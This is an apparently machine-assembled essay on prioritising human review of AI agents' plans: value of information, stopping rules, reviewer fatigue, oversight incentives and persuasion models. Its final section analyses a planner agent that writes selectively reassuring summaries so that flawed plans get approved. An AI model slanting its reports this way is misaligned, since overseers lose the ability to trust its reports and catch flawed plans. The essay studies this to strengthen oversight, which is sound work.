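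This ranking differs from the verdict-flip test because a detail that could flip the verdict is still worth little if it is almost certainly fine. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* draws a similar distinction between partial perfect information and one-way sensitivity analysis, the standard practice of varying one figure at a time. According to *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters*, the value of learning a figure depends on how uncertain it is, how strongly it affects the result, and how close the decision is. *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* also points out that the value of knowing everything does not show how much each figure contributes.

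*Uptake Rates of Risk-Reducing Surgeries for Women at Increased Risk*, a study of genetic testing for women at increased risk of breast and ovarian cancer, gives an example of such a ranking. It puts the value of knowing every figure in its model at 1,680 euros per person. Knowing how many women choose preventive surgery is worth 239 euros, compared with 207 for cancer rates among carriers of the risky gene variants, 188 for how much the surgery reduces risk, and 154 for the quality-of-life figures. The standard errors are about 25 euros, so the first two may be in the wrong order.

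The four values add up to 788 euros, less than half of the total. Part of the gap may come from figures outside the four groups, but a gap can also arise when several answers together change a decision that none of them would change alone. In the loyalty plan, the values add up to the total of 50 because the reviewer repairs each fault separately, but they may not when one verdict covers the whole plan.

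### Steps that are dangerous only together

With the migration payoffs, the reviewer must approve or reject the plan, and the threshold for rejecting it is a 10% chance of a flaw. Suppose a plan is flawed only if two of its steps are both wrong, and each step has an independent 9% chance of being wrong. The chance of a flaw is then 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.81%, so the reviewer would approve the plan unread.

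If the reviewer reads the first step and it is wrong, the chance of a flaw rises to 9%. That is still below the threshold, so the verdict doesn't change and the reading was worth nothing. By symmetry, reading only the second step is also worth nothing. A reviewer who reads both will reject exactly the flawed plans, which saves 0.0081 × 900, or about 7.3. Ranking the parts by their separate values would put both steps at the bottom.

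Statisticians and economists call pieces of information complements when they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In an extreme case, an export script and an import script each use either day-first or month-first dates, and all four combinations are equally likely. The plan works if the scripts match. Reading one script leaves the chance of a mismatch at 50%, and reading both shows whether they match. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) analyses two signals with this structure. On its measure of accuracy, each signal is worth 0 alone and the two are worth 1/4 together.

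The opposite case is substitutes, where learning one thing makes the other less valuable. If two pages both give the location of the backup, the second is worth nothing once the reviewer has read the first, so adding their separate values would count the same fact twice. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that the same two signals can be substitutes for one decision and complements for another. Suppose each page also describes a different date script. A reviewer worried only about the backup needs to read just one page, but a reviewer worried only about the dates needs both.

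It is unknown how often complements occur in real plans. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) warns about them but found none in the human-AI decision tasks it studied, such as spotting faked videos. Plans seem more likely than those tasks to contain complements, because later steps act on the results of earlier ones.

A plan with 40 steps has 780 pairs of steps, too many to check. The pairs worth reviewing are those that touch the same data, use the same permissions or spend the same money. In the loyalty plan, the agent might delete the old accounts on Thursday, while the contract has the vendor copy members' points from those accounts on Friday, though each part is reasonable alone. One step may give administrator rights to an account and another may hand that account to a contractor, or two purchases may each fit a budget that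 cannot cover both.

A reviewer can save time by reading a pair in sequence and checking the second step only if the first is wrong, since one sound step clears the pair. If each step takes ten minutes to check and that time is worth 2, the average time spent is worth 2.18, which leaves 5.1 of the 7.3. If one step is quicker to check, the reviewer should start there.

A single step becomes worth reading if the reviewer can have it repaired. Suppose the reviewer can send back a plan with a wrong first step and get a sound one, which reduces the payoff by 20. If the first step is wrong, approving the plan has an expected payoff of 10, while sending it back has a payoff of 80. Reading only the first step has a 0.09 chance of finding it wrong, so it is worth 0.09 × 70, or 6.3, even though most of the errors it catches would have been harmless.

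### When to stop reading

The difficulty with pairs is a general weakness of judging each reading by what it achieves alone. Computer scientists met the same weakness in programs that must decide how long to compute before acting. Around 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed rational metareasoning, a theory of how a program should choose its computations. A computation, such as looking further ahead in a chess game, is worth the improvement it brings to the eventual decision minus the value of the resources it uses. Under the rule in *Learning to select computations* (2017), the program keeps computing while any computation has positive value, then takes the action that looks best.

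The value of a computation should include what the program might do next, such as a second computation that the first makes worthwhile. According to *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), calculating this value exactly is infeasible in general. Programs therefore often use a shortcut, the myopic rule, which values each computation as if the program had to act immediately afterwards. The rule for dividing reading time is also this kind of shortcut.

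Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove in *Selecting Computations* that this shortcut may recommend stopping too early, but is always right when it recommends another computation. They also prove that stopping is right if the shortcut would stop now and at every later point the program could reach. The loyalty plan meets that condition. Reading a part only lowers its product, and repairing a fault lowers it further, so a part that isn't worth a minute now won't become worth one later. The plan with two linked steps doesn't meet the condition, because finding the first step wrong makes the second worth reading.

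Weak evidence can fail the same test. Suppose a migration plan has a 0.6% chance of a flaw. The five-minute reading and the ten-minute rollback reading are each worth nothing alone, because the reviewer should still approve the plan after a single alarm. But if the two readings make their mistakes independently, alarms from both raise the chance of a flaw to about 37%. A reviewer who does the short reading, follows up any alarm with the rollback reading, and rejects the plan only if both raise alarms gains about 2.1 per plan for a cost of 1.1.

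Designers of AI agents use both the theory and the shortcut. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), on agents that operate software through its screens, applies the comparison of benefit and cost to the agent's reasoning, its use of tools and its checks on results. Dong and colleagues built an agent that questions its user and follows the myopic rule, valuing each question as if no other would follow. With the two linked steps, it would ask nothing unless one of its questions covered both.

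*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) acknowledges the same problem in planning programs, since its one-step assumption can undervalue thinking that helps only after many cycles. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton's *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) proposes a way around it for choosing tests, by estimating the combined effect of a large set of tests instead of taking them one at a time. A reviewer can do something similar by weighing two or three related readings together before deciding that none of them is worthwhile.

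Hay and colleagues also show that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For the migration plan, this limit is again three hours. It applies to the average, so the best policy can run well past it on some evenings. A reviewer who has found something suspicious and now puts the chance of a flaw at 10% has up to 90 to gain, which could justify several more hours.

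One example has two uncertain options and a third whose value is known. The option to inspect first changes as the value of the third rises, so no fixed score for each option gives the right order of inspection. For a reviewer, the third option is rejecting the plan. When the reviewer must approve or reject the whole plan, the best page to open first can depend on how bad it would be to reject it.

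A reviewer who can only reject a plan may stop reading at the first fatal flaw, but one who sends faults back for repair should continue. In *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection*, a study of people checking aircraft engine blades, one blade had two defects. An inspector found the larger defect and moved on to the next blade, while an engineer kept looking and found both. If one defect is enough to scrap the blade, the inspector saved time. But if a workshop will repair the defect it knows about and refit the blade, the inspector made a dangerous mistake.

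### Whether to look for flaws or for proof

A reviewer who must approve or reject the plan as a whole can look for proof that it is flawed, such as a line that wipes the backup, or proof that it is sound, such as a successful trial run on a copy of the database. Suppose the reviewer has time for only one attempt, and either kind of search succeeds half the time when there is something to find.

At a 4% chance of a flaw, the reviewer leans towards approval. Looking for a flaw catches half of the flawed plans and is worth 18. Looking for proof that the plan is sound is worth nothing, because failing to find it raises the chance of a flaw to only 7.7% and the reviewer still approves. At 20%, the reviewer leans towards rejection, so looking for a flaw is worth nothing and looking for proof is worth 40. The two searches are equally valuable at 10%, the approval threshold.

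A reviewer who can look only once should therefore seek evidence against the verdict they are leaning towards. *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2018) proves this for a simple case, then extends the analysis to a person who can keep looking. In the model, the person chooses between two actions, and delay lowers their payoff. They can divide their attention between two sources, each of which can occasionally provide conclusive proof of one state of the world. Someone who looks for a flaw and doesn't find one becomes a little more confident that the plan is sound.

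The best strategy depends on how much effort looking takes and how sure the person is at the start. If looking takes a lot of effort, they should act at once. If it takes a moderate amount, they should act at once if nearly certain, and otherwise look for evidence against their leaning until they find it or become confident enough to act without it. If it takes little effort, the same applies, except in a middle range of beliefs, where they should look for proof that their leaning is right.

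The two economists illustrate the middle range with a person who gains 1 for the right action and loses 1 for the wrong one, can look at most twice, and loses 0.125 for each look. If proof exists, a search finds it 85% of the time. If the person thinks one state is between 73% and 93% likely, they should look once for proof against it and then act. Between 50% and 73%, they should first look for proof of it. Finding none counts against that state but leaves enough doubt to make a second look worthwhile. Someone at 70% who first looked for proof against it and found none would become so confident that a second look would not be worth the 0.125.

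With unlimited time, a person in the middle range who keeps finding nothing eventually becomes so unsure that they split their attention equally between the two sources. They continue until they have proof, so they never make a mistake but may take a long time. A person who starts out more confident decides faster and is sometimes wrong. Under rational inattention, by contrast, the share of approved plans that are flawed is the same whatever the reviewer believes at the start, provided that reading is worthwhile at all.

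The advice for confident reviewers is more reliable than the advice for unsure ones. Most plans from a good agent start well below the threshold, so the reviewer leans towards approval, and reading is a natural way to look for flaws. Proof that a plan is sound is much rarer in practice than in the model, because no single page of a forty-page plan can provide it, and only a full trial run comes close. If a plan could go either way and a trial is easy to run, the reviewer should consider running one before reading the scripts.

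### A one-page procedure

1. Split the plan into actions, and put each action together with its target and its test. Note the data, permissions and money that each one uses.
2. For each action, write down the chance of a fault, the loss if it passes, and the minutes of reading that would find about two faults in three. Rough figures will do.
3. Multiply the chance by the loss and divide by the minutes. Rank the actions by the result.
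4. List the pairs of actions that share data, permissions or money. Where a combination could do serious damage, give the pair its own line in the ranking, and read the quicker action first.
5. Decide what a minute is worth today, and cross off every line that falls below it.
6. Read the top line. Halve its score each time you have read for about 70% of the minutes you wrote down without finding anything, and move on when another line has a higher score.
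7. If you find a fault that the agent can repair, name it and continue with the rest of the plan. If it is a reason to reject the plan whatever else you find, stop.
8. If one verdict has to cover the whole plan and you are inclined to approve it, look for the fact that would make you reject it. If you are inclined to reject it, look for the fact that would make you approve it. If you are unsure and a trial run is cheap, start with the trial.
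9. Before you stop, check whether two of the remaining readings could change the verdict together, even if neither could do so alone.
10. Record which parts you did not read.

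## One reviewer, many plans

The stopping rules so far need a value for a minute of the reviewer's time, and the examples assumed one. When several plans are waiting, the other plans determine that value, because the reviewer can't spend the same minute on two plans.

Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes and 20 plans. Six of the plans migrate larger databases, and reading the copy check in each takes ten minutes instead of five but is still worth 16.8.

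| Plans | Value of reading each | Minutes each | Value per minute | Read within the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 10 | 3 | all 4 |
| 6 | 16.8 | 10 | 1.68 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 | none |

The reviewer ranks the plans by value per minute and reads down the list until time runs out. This makes the hour worth 4 × 30 + 2 × 16.8, or 153.6, compared with about 104 if the reviewer read the plans in random order. For each of the other 14 plans, the reviewer either picks the better verdict without reading the plan or leaves it until tomorrow.

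Ranking plans by value alone would give long plans too much priority. A plan worth 40 that takes 30 minutes to read would rank first, but reading it would leave no time for one plan worth 30 and two worth 16.8 each, which are worth 63.6 together. Ranking by value per minute can also lose some value, because the last few minutes may be too short for the next plan, but this loss is never more than the value of the first plan that doesn't fit.

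One plan can appear on the list several times, once for each block of reading time. If the first ten minutes on a plan are worth 30 and the next ten are worth 9, the reviewer should read any other plans where ten minutes are worth more than 9 before coming back to it.

### The price of a minute

A minute of the reviewer's time is worth 1.68, the value per minute at the cut-off. With ten more minutes, the reviewer would read another of the larger migrations, and with ten fewer, would drop one. This value holds for up to 40 minutes gained or 20 minutes lost, after which the reviewer would add or drop plans from a different row.

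The reviewer can use this value of a minute in every other decision about time. In the loyalty plan, the formula for dividing time gave 26 minutes to the deletion step and 23 to the contract when a minute was worth 0.2. At 1.68, it gives them 4.7 and 1.7 minutes, and none to the message. A ten-minute interruption takes time worth 16.8.

The firm can also use the price to tell whether it has enough reviewers. A second reviewer could spend an hour reading the other four migrations and four of the small plans. That hour would be worth 83.2 and cost the firm 12. The firm should buy more reading time whenever the price of a minute is well above the wage, which is 0.2 a minute here.

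Plans usually arrive through the day, so the reviewer can't rank them all at the start. They can instead reuse yesterday's cutoff of 1.68 a minute and read any plan where reading is worth more than that as it comes in. The cutoff is too low if a backlog builds up and too high if the reviewer runs out of plans to read.

### Ranking takes time too

To rank the plans, the reviewer needs a rough idea of what is in each one. If a glance takes one minute per plan, ranking 20 plans takes a third of the hour and leaves 40 minutes to read the four best, worth 120. If a glance takes two minutes, there is time left to read only two plans, and the reviewer would have done better to skip the ranking and read in random order. A firm with a long queue therefore needs a way to sort it that takes little of the reviewer's time, such as a program that scores each plan before anyone opens it.

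Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a limit on how much such a program can help. In the model, a cheap screen scores K items, and a person carefully checks the B items with the highest scores. The screen's contribution to what the person learns grows at most in proportion to

√(J × K × B)

where J is the mutual information between an item's score and whether the item is worth checking. Screening four times as many plans can therefore at best double that contribution. The benefit also depends on whether some scores stand out. If the scores follow a bell curve, it grows only logarithmically as the queue gets longer. You measures success by the uncertainty removed, whatever is at stake, so a firm should still multiply each plan's chance of a flaw by its loss.

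### When attention wears out

The queue example assumes that the reviewer reads the sixth plan as well as the first. If the reviewer's attention wears out, each plan they read makes them read later plans less well, so escalating more decisions to a person can increase the number of dangerous ones that get approved.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates this for a coding agent. Turan labelled 125 possible actions by hand, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Most were deliberately hard to judge, such as a deployment to a test server or a deletion command that looks alarming but does no harm. A guard, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out, gave every action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest. The guard let actions scoring below a cut-off go ahead and sent the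 others to a simulated reviewer.

The reviewer's reliability follows an assumed fatigue curve:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests so far − capacity))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20% at the 65th. Turan then varied the guard's cut-off and counted the dangerous actions that either the guard let pass or the tired reviewer approved.

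At a capacity of 25, the best policy escalated 64% of actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones (about 35 of 83). When the guard escalated everything, 57% got through (about 47). At a capacity of 10, 56% got through at the best escalation rate and 69% with full escalation. At a capacity of 50, the figures were 22% and 39%.

This is a simulation by one author, with no real reviewer. Turan states that the pattern follows directly from the assumed curve and knows of no measured curve for people who review agents' actions, although human vigilance declines in other kinds of monitoring. The levels are also unreliable, because the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, which biases the figures down, and the guard is weak on these hard cases, which biases them up. The order of the actions probably matters too. If the dangerous ones were spread evenly through the queue, the formula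 would give about 52% with full escalation instead of 57%.

Even the labels are open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly compliant reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among the three roles was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

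The simulation is still useful for working out how much one request lowers the value of those that follow. Suppose the reviewer has just passed their capacity and 20 more requests will follow, each worth 16.8 to a fresh reviewer. On Turan's curve, one extra request now lowers the value of each by 2%, a total loss of 6.7. An extra request worth 4 would therefore do more harm than good, even if it took no time to review. It would do no harm at the end of the day, when no other requests follow. If the queue is known in advance, the reviewer can therefore counter fatigue by reading the most valuable plans first. When requests arrive unpredictably, the guard has to hold some back.

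Turan therefore describes oversight as a problem of allocating a limited resource as well as detecting risk. The guard in the simulation still escalates by risk score alone. Turan leaves for future work a policy that weighs the expected benefit of each review against the reviewer's remaining attention.

### Deciding when to call the human

Many agents call a person when their confidence falls below a fixed level, but the right level depends on how much a minute of the reviewer's time is worth. In the migration example, the five-minute reading is worth 545p − 5, where p is the prior probability that the plan is unsound. If a minute is worth 0.2, the reading is worthwhile when p is above 1.1%. If a busy queue raises the value of a minute to 1.68, p must be above 2.5%. The agent should therefore call the reviewer when it is less than 98.9% sure that its plan is sound in the first case, and less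 than 97.5% sure in the second.

Dong and colleagues' agent instead weighs the expected benefit of each question against the penalty for asking it, using a language model's estimates of how likely each answer is. In a further test on their mixture of animal guessing and medical diagnosis, they ran the agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash at five penalty levels and hand-tuned the simpler rules separately for each level.

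| Price per question | Best hand-tuned rule | Its score | Score of the value-of-information agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The best hand-tuned rule changes as the penalty for each question rises, so no fixed level is always best. But the value-of-information agent scores lower than the best hand-tuned rule at the two highest penalties, and at the highest it does worse than asking nothing. With accurate beliefs, it would on average do at least as well as asking nothing, since it asks only when it expects to gain. The model probably overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found its probabilities reasonable for animals and less so for diseases, where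 a correct answer scored ten times as much. They also kept the penalty the same from one question to the next, so their agent doesn't account for a user getting tired.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add the option of acting first and letting the user correct the result. Their method, REVOIR, assigns weights to a short list of guesses about what the user wants. It simulates how the user would answer a question and how they would correct a finished answer, then picks the route with the higher expected value after subtracting the user's effort.

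In a test on ambiguous questions with GPT-5.4-mini, two methods were almost as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. One was a rule that asked until its uncertainty fell below a fixed level, and the other was a variant that chose the most informative questions regardless of their effect on the answer. When users could correct the answers, REVOIR needed the fewest questions and corrections in total.

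The other test was a simulated kitchen, in which the agent cooks for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for types of user it had seen examples of and 56% for new types. An agent trained specially to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked scored about six points lower than REVOIR. The users in both tests were language models. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so, like the myopic rule, it can miss questions that are useful only together.

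Checking a step before approval is worth less if the firm can undo the step later. If a step has a 4% chance of a fault that would lose the firm 900, checking it is worth up to 36. If the firm can reverse the same fault for 20, checking is worth at most 0.8, which justifies about half a minute of reading at a price of 1.68 per minute.

The method in *When Should Humans Step In?*, which picks the aspects of a scientific paper that people should judge, gives each aspect a score,

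(relevance to the outcome)² × (variation in human judgement that the AI's assessment does not predict)

and sends the reviewer to the aspects with the highest scores. A large gap between the AI and people does not matter by itself. An AI that always scores two points too high is easy to correct, while one that gives nearly every paper the same score leaves people with the work.

The researchers applied this to 3,408 papers submitted in 2019 and 2021 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and tried to predict each paper's average score from its reviewers. GPT-5-mini's own scores were off by 1.87 points on average, on a scale of 1 to 10. A statistical model using its assessments of ten aspects reduced the error to about 0.70, and human judgements on all ten reduced it to about 0.48. For each of three AI models, adding human judgements on only three aspects brought the error within 0.013 of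 the full human review's. The error was 0.08 to 0.17 higher when the aspects were picked at random, and 0.08 to 0.14 higher when they were the ones on which the AI and people were most likely to disagree.

A language model extracted the human judgements from existing reviews, and the scores to predict came from those same reviews. The result held up reasonably well when the judgements and the scores came from different reviewers. The researchers don't claim to save reviewers time, since someone asked about three aspects may still have to read the whole paper. Someone asked about three aspects of a forty-page plan may likewise have to read all of it.

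The method picked the same three aspects for every paper (claims and evidence, originality, and significance), so a fixed checklist did as well. A short checklist might also be enough for a firm whose plans resemble one another. But the method never picked ethics, because under 4% of reviews discussed it. The researchers recommend that people always check such topics, whatever the scores, and fully review some randomly chosen cases. The equivalent of such a topic in a plan is a rare step that could do great damage, such as deleting backups.

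Fixed confidence levels are useful in some settings. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that the best policy in its setting let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people along with the AI's prediction. A fixed level is easy to run and explain, and it works when the cases have similar stakes and the reviewer is about equally busy every day. A firm whose queue contains both folder renamings and database deletions needs to consider the value of reading each plan.

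### Paying for vigilance

A firm can work out how carefully its reviewers should read and still fail to get them to do it. Suppose careful reading catches 90% of flaws with no false alarms, but a reviewer would need 2 per plan to make up for the effort. The firm can't see how carefully anyone reads, so it pays a bonus for every verdict that turns out right.

A reviewer who approves everything unread gets the bonus whenever the plan is sound. Careful reading earns an extra bonus only when the plan is flawed and the reviewer catches it, which has a probability of 0.9p. The reviewer will therefore read carefully only if

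bonus ≥ 2 / (0.9 × p)

| Share of plans flawed | Bonus needed per right verdict | Value of careful reading per plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 81 |
| 4% | 56 | 32 |
| 1% | 222 | 8.1 |
| 0.1% | 2,222 | 0.8 |

Careful reading is worth the effort when more than about 0.25% of plans are flawed. But when fewer than about 5% are flawed, the bonus costs the firm more than it gains from the reading. Between those rates, the firm would like its reviewers to read carefully but would lose money by paying them this bonus to do it. It could cut the fixed wage to pay for the bonus, but at 12 an hour there is little to cut.

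As AI errors become rarer, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may respond by delaying better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. All three can be rational even where people and AI together would produce the best results. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds the possibility that reviewers misjudge how good the agent is, which may also lead them to put in the wrong amount of effort.

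Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. If pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct results, the average payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. For more elaborate schemes that depend only on accuracy, such as a large prize for a perfect month, they prove only that the average payment must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p, so it still rises without bound as errors become rarer. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p becomes a hundred times as large and its logarithm three times as large. The proofs assume that pay never drops below zero, so the firm can't fine reviewers.

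The theorem does not cover a firm that pays reviewers for catching flaws instead of for being right. At a 1% flaw rate, a bounty of 222 for each flaw caught would give the same incentive as the bonus in the table and cost an average of only 2 per plan. But the reviewer would collect no bounty on most days, and people who dislike risk value a rare large payment at less than its average. The bounty would have to be larger for them, and the increase would have to grow as flaws became rarer. The firm would also have to check that each reported flaw was real.

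Yin and colleagues propose planting flawed cases and paying a bonus for each one caught. If the firm plants a flawed plan in 5% of reviews, a bonus of 44 per catch makes careful reading worth the effort. The average payment is again 2 per review, but now it stays there however good the agent becomes, because the firm controls how often the planted flaws appear. To make a flawed plan, the firm can alter a sound one or reuse an old one with a known flaw. It must ensure that the agent never carries out a planted plan and that reviewers can't recognise one without reading it.

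The scheme depends on reviewers who know the rates and respond to them as the model predicts. In tests by Yin and colleagues, it reduced the budget needed for equally precise estimates by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data, but they assumed the relationship between effort and accuracy. Real people do seem to respond to incentives. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues identify the usual ways of rewarding decisions as one reason people rely too much on AI advice.

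Wharton's summary suggests that an AI with predictable weaknesses would be a cheaper remedy. Suppose 1% of the agent's plans are flawed, all of them among the tenth that involve a new hosting provider. The flaw rate among those plans is 10%, so a bonus of 22 is enough, and the firm pays it on only one plan in ten. The average payment falls from about 222 per plan to about 2.2, and the reviewer can approve the other nine in ten unread.

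## When the planner writes the summary

The agent that writes a plan usually also writes the summary, so it decides which facts the reviewer sees. The earlier examples assumed this selection was neutral. Choosing the facts is hard even for a summariser with no interests of its own, because each true line it adds draws attention from the others.

### A summariser that wants the right verdict

In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) ask whether withholding true information can help an inattentive person make better decisions. In their model, someone well-meaning, such as a teacher, chooses what information to offer. The reader decides how much of it to take in, which requires effort, and then acts. The teacher cares only about the quality of the decision, not the reader's effort. The reader can skip any of the information offered but can't learn anything the teacher withholds.

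They prove that full information is best in every such problem if and only if there is a single issue, meaning the state has only two possible values. Information can then only help the reader tell those two values apart. With several issues, the reader may study the less important ones, and the teacher can sometimes improve the decision by leaving those out.

*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) uses an exam to work out what a teacher should leave out. Each statement on the exam is true, false or uncertain. The student answers with a number from −1 (false) to 1 (true), with 0 for uncertain, and loses the square of the distance from the right answer. Learning takes more effort the further it moves the student's beliefs. Suppose the three answers are equally common and effort has a weight of 0.7 on the model's scale. If the teacher explains everything, the student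 learns only whether each statement leans towards true or false, and treats the uncertain ones as leaning one way or the other. The student's best answers are then 2/3 and −2/3, and the average loss is 0.22. If the teacher instead presents about 14% of the true and false statements as uncertain, the average loss falls to 0.09. The label "uncertain" is now less informative, so it takes less effort to learn, and the student finds it just worthwhile to learn all three labels.

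If the student's cost of attention is below 0.5, the teacher should explain everything, and if it is above 2, the student learns nothing whatever the teacher does. The distortion helps only between those values, and the teacher has to know the student's cost to get it right.

If the only issue is whether a plan is sound or flawed, a well-meaning summariser should hold nothing back. When flaws differ in size, their size is a second issue. For example, with the migration payoffs, a 4% prior and λ = 200, half of all flawed plans might lose 400 and the other half 1,400, which keeps the average loss at 900.

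| What the reviewer can learn | Flawed plans missed, per 1,000 submitted | Payoff before attention | Attention cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a flaw, and its size | 13 | 86.4 | 12.9 | 73.5 |
| Only whether there is a flaw | 4 | 86.9 | 16.2 | 70.7 |

A reviewer who can learn a flaw's size puts little effort into the smaller flaws and approves about two-thirds of the plans that contain them. If the reviewer can't tell the sizes apart, they read more carefully because any flaw might be large. Hiding the size improves the verdicts by 0.5 per plan but takes 3.3 more in reviewer attention. A firm that pays for its reviewers' time should count both, which makes a summary that reveals the size better. In this model, a summariser should withhold information only if it ignores the effort of reading.

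The summariser also gains nothing by withholding details when the reviewer's time is fixed. In their slides for *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (2019), Bloedel and Segal begin by asking whether to give the boss "all the details" or an executive summary. If the boss has a fixed capacity for information and uses all of it, full disclosure is always best, because the boss and the summariser then want to use that capacity in the same way.

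The best summary is different when the reader can choose how much of it to read. According to Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, a summariser with the same interests as the reader should give full detail where little is at stake and group together the cases where more is at stake. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel explains that the summariser gives a definite recommendation where the right action is clear-cut and lets the reader learn the rest. For the migration, "reject, because it wipes its own backup" would need no elaboration, but a rollback procedure that might or might not be adequate should be described in full.

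This advice assumes that the summariser follows a fixed rule that the reader knows. Without such a rule, even a well-meaning summariser has a reason to exaggerate, because a reader who thinks the stakes are higher will be more careful. The reader learns to discount the exaggeration, and in Bloedel and Segal's model the summary can then convey at most which action is better. An agent whose summaries have no track record may therefore convey only "approve" or "reject", however much it writes.

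### A summariser that wants approval

Suppose the planner gains from approval whether or not the plan is sound. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) presents the standard model, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. In the example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses how to investigate but must report the full result. His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

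Plan review has the same structure. Suppose 20% of plans are flawed, so a reviewer with no further information would reject them all. Out of 900 plans, 720 are sound and 180 are flawed. The summary reads "looks fine" for all 720 sound plans and 80 (44%) of the flawed ones. Of these 800 plans, 10% are flawed, which is exactly the approval threshold, so the reviewer may as well approve them. The reviewer then approves 89% of all plans. The 720 sound ones gain 72,000 and the 80 flawed ones lose 72,000, so the reviewer does no better than by rejecting everything unread. An accurate summary would have been worth 80 per plan.

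The summary separates some flawed plans from the rest, but the planner has designed it to keep all the benefit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is typical. When the best summary for the planner leaves the reviewer unsure, the reviewer is indifferent between two actions. When it leads the reviewer to the action the planner likes least, the reviewer is certain that this action is right. A reviewer should therefore trust a warning from a planner that wants approval, but give its reassurance little weight until the record justifies more.

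With a 4% prior that a plan is bad, the reviewer would approve it unread. A planner that wants approval then has no reason to write an informative summary, because real information could only lead to some rejections. If it writes "looks fine" for every plan, approval stays at 100% and the reviewer misses information that would be worth 36 per plan. A good reputation can therefore make such a planner's summaries less informative.

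A firm can get a more informative summary by setting a stricter standard than its own threshold requires. Suppose it commits to approving only plans with at most a 2% chance of a flaw. If the prior chance of a flaw is 20%, the planner can then say "looks fine" of only 8% of flawed plans if it wants any approvals, and the firm's average payoff rises from 0 to 65. The firm has to keep to the 2% limit even though a plan with a 5% chance of a flaw would be worth approving. If reviewers make exceptions for such plans, the planner has less reason to reveal more.

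### When the reviewer can check

Unlike the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a plan reviewer can investigate by opening the plan. Matysková's *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Information Acquisition* (2018) lets the receiver gather further information at the entropy-based cost used in rational inattention. She proves that the sender has an optimal strategy that reveals enough that the receiver never chooses to check. This is because the sender can, without changing the outcome, reveal at the start whatever the receiver would have gone on to learn.

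For the reviewer at λ = 200, reading stops being worthwhile once the chance of a flaw falls to 0.44%. A planner facing that reviewer can describe only 1.8% of flawed plans as "looks fine", because a less reliable summary would lead the reviewer to read the plan.

| What the reviewer has, at a 20% prior | Flawed plans described as fine | Plans approved | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's summary only | 44% | 89% | 0 |
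| The plan only, at λ = 200 | – | 50% | 18 |
| Both | 1.8% | 80% | 77 |
| An accurate summary | 0% | 80% | 80 |

The reviewer who has both the summary and the plan never opens the plan, but being able to open it is worth 77. If the firm stopped giving reviewers access to the plans, or time to read them, the planner could go back to describing 44% of flawed plans as fine. Anything that makes reading harder has the same effect on a smaller scale. If a long queue doubles λ to 400, the planner can describe 10% of flawed plans as fine, and the payoff falls to 61.

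Being able to check doesn't always help the reader. Matysková gives cases in which the sender responds by disclosing much less, and the receiver ends up worse off as well. This can happen when the sender dislikes a particular action or wants to keep the receiver from considering it. A reviewer who can also send plans back has an extra action of this kind, so the figures for two verdicts may be too optimistic.

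Matysková also assumes that the summary takes no effort to read. Bloedel and Segal drop that assumption and find that the sender tends to disclose more when paying attention takes more effort. But when the sender's and reader's interests differ, some of that detail may serve to distract, and the reader makes more mistakes. A long, candid-looking summary is therefore weak evidence of candour. Reviewers can partly protect themselves by writing the list for the verdict-flip test before they open the summary.

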